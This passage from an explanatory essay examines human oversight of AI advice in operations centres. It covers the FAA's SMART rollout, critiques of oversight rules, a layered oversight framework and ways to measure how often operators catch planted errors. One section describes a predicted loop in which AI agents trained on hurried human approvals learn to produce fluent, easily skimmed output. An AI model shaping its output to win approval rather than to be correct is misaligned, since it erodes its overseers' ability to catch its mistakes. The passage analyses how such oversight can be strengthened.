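- How much weight should staff give its recommendations?
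- Can a controller or traffic specialist override a recommendation after local leaders have accepted it?
- Does the FAA record which recommendations people accept and which they override?
- Which measurements will decide whether the 90-day evaluation has succeeded?

In their letter, the lawmakers also point out that White House guidance already treats AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. Agencies must test such AI before using it, have its impact assessment independently reviewed, and train its operators. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had met these requirements or waived any of them. In mid-October, weeks after SMART had entered use, the FAA said it was still testing the tool and training employees.

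The FAA did not pause, and on 10 November it extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 US en-route centres. This was 50 days into what the lawmakers had understood to be a 90-day evaluation before any national rollout. According to FAA results reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026), SMART had by then helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

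That is about 30 hours of flying time in total, a real but small benefit. The figures are weak evidence of reliability. Even if each flight had involved a separate recommendation and all 180 had been sound, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. The figures also leave out the recommendations that staff declined, so it is impossible to tell from them whether anyone caught a bad one.

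Three days after the expansion, the FAA halted flights across the country for nearly five hours. It attributed the halt to a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART, which does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still received no substantive information to prove that the FAA had validated SMART before the rollout. They asked for a reply by 30 November and raised reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who voiced safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly.

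The lawmakers' letters do not show that SMART is unsafe, and declining a schedule change is far less urgent than declining a collision warning. However, evidence about the people who review SMART's advice is missing. Three groups handle each recommendation. Each group could check it separately, or each could assume that another has checked it, as the analyst and the operators did at Marshall.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

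In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green criticises assurances that people remain in charge. He examined 41 policies and argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that such policies rely on. The policies can also do harm, because a government agency can use a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person officially has the last word. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the agency and the developer can blame that person. Gaube and colleagues also worry about an "illusion of control" and add that overseers may become scapegoats.

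Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review the plan and reject it.

Green's pessimism about human oversight is too general for operations centres. Operators can know things that the software cannot find out, as the security analysts who used the Companion did. But Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, because the Swedish dispatchers' overrides made their choices less accurate on average. Those overrides would still have counted as a safeguard under a rule that simply left the decision to the dispatchers.

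An agency can collect much of this evidence before it puts a tool into use by running a limited trial like those in Copenhagen and Sweden. The FAA could, for example, run SMART on some days without showing its recommendations and have specialists judge afterwards which ones were sound.

### Do AI agents erode the skills that oversight needs?

A trial tests people who still have their skills. Mitchell and colleagues argue that these skills will fade, especially when people oversee AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little human involvement. Their argument extends Bainbridge's:

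1. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can review them, and repeatedly asks for approval.
2. The person gets tired and starts approving without much thought. Some programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do.
3. Because the agent does most of the work, the person gets less practice at it and becomes worse at spotting mistakes.
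4. Developers may use approvals to train the next version. If tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the software learns to produce more of it.

The fourth step is the newest part of the argument, because the automation Bainbridge described did not learn from its operators. Operators' responses may make poor training data, since the customer-support assistant became less accurate when its developers trained it on workers' rejections. But the full loop, in which careless approval and worsening software reinforce each other, is still a prediction, and nobody has yet measured it in an operations centre.

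The third step has better support, though little of it comes from control rooms. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into general AI use, self-reports from programmers and early results such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Gaube and colleagues cite evidence closer to an operator's work, an observational study of deskilling risk among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies.

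Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, which requires following a plan as it unfolds. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that trained operators will fail to adapt.

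Critics also argue that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Their opponents partly agree, but reply that a tired person may not read an explanation properly, and that no screen can make up for an overly long shift. Experience with the Companion supports both sides, since its screenshots made checking easier but one analyst stopped working without it.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what people want, will not need this kind of oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances that developers have not demonstrated. Operations centres would need to oversee even a perfectly aligned agent, because it would still recommend splitting the substation if nobody had told it about the damaged joint on line C.

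Their remedies include having operators record their own view before seeing the advice, regular work without AI, enforced breaks, and overseers who do not benefit from approving. These seem more practical in operations centres than in most offices, because many centres already have shifts, simulators and mandatory training.

### Dividing oversight between several groups

Gaube and colleagues respond to this pessimism by expecting less of the operator. They define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary. They consider it effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

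To monitor a system, people need to have relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, and an action that is feasible at the time. A right to override gives them only the authority. In the grid example, the operator had the authority to reject the split, but the information about line C was in another system.

They apply the framework to air traffic control software that predicts traffic and recommends ways to avoid collisions. Oversight has three layers:

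| Layer | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | Controllers and supervisors | Accept, change or override advice, ask a pilot or colleague to verify it, or switch off a faulty function |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers | Study logs of accepted and rejected advice, replay incidents, and correct or retrain the software |
| Compliance | Safety and audit staff | Demand evidence, order corrections, or suspend the system |

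The division suits the problem. A controller has seconds to decide about one recommendation and cannot discover that the software is wrong in one kind of weather. An engineer who studies six months of logs can, but too late to help with today's aircraft. The letter about SMART contains questions for every layer, from whether a controller can override a recommendation to who will run the evaluation.

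The example is still only a plan. Twenty researchers developed the framework after a 2025 seminar and tried it on four cases, including this one, to see whether it helped people think through roles and risks. They did not test whether it helps controllers catch more errors. They acknowledge that real-time oversight could fail if the workload is heavy or if it is unclear how controllers and supervisors divide responsibilities, and adding more layers could make those responsibilities less clear.

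### What a regulator could measure

Regulators could ask operations centres for evidence that oversight works, as well as for procedures. Centres could plant known errors in the software's advice and count how many the operators catch. Mitchell and colleagues propose this for AI agents and suggest that operators who miss an error could be given a break, different duties or retraining. Operations centres could run these tests most safely in a simulator or a replay of past traffic, where nobody can carry out a bad plan.

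The test needs enough errors to estimate how often a crew catches them. If a crew catches 7 out of 10, its true catch rate could be from about 35% to 93%. With 35 out of 50, the range narrows to about 55% to 82%. The errors should resemble real ones, such as an outdated limit or a missing fault. The test should also include some advice that looks odd but is right, because otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting anything unusual.

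Regulators could also compare the time available for a decision with the time a proper check takes. Suppose that, under a normal workload, nine out of ten operators can check a switching plan within 12 minutes. If 30% of recommendations arrive less than 12 minutes before a decision is due, many operators will be unable to verify them, even if the rules allow them to override the tool. The centre could then provide the advice earlier, make the check quicker, or show that the tool is reliable enough to follow unchecked in those cases. Logs can also reveal skipped checks. For example, an operator who approves a plan after 15 seconds has not used a simulation that takes two minutes to run.

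Override rates are as hard to interpret as acceptance rates. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for a falling override rate as a sign that people are giving in to the software, but the rate would also fall if the software improved. A regulator therefore needs to know how many of the rejections were correct.

Suppose a crew is tested on 20 wrong recommendations and 80 right ones. Before new training, it rejects 15 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones. Afterwards, it rejects 18 of the wrong ones and 24 of the right ones. The crew now catches 90% of the errors instead of 75%, but it also rejects 30% of the good advice instead of 10%. If only 1% of advice is wrong in real use, the crew would catch 15 more errors per 10,000 recommendations and reject 1,980 more good recommendations. Under the cost model, ignoring the time spent on checks, the training is worthwhile only if accepting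 a wrong recommendation loses more than 132 times as much as accepting a right one gains.

Independent reviewers could estimate the same rates from live use by judging a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations. But at an error rate of 1%, they would have to judge about 5,000 recommendations to find 50 wrong ones, so planted errors would still be needed.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to perform well on the measure instead of the job. An operator whose pay depended on catching planted errors might reject good advice to be safe. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring results for whole crews and tools and barring managers from using them to rate individuals.
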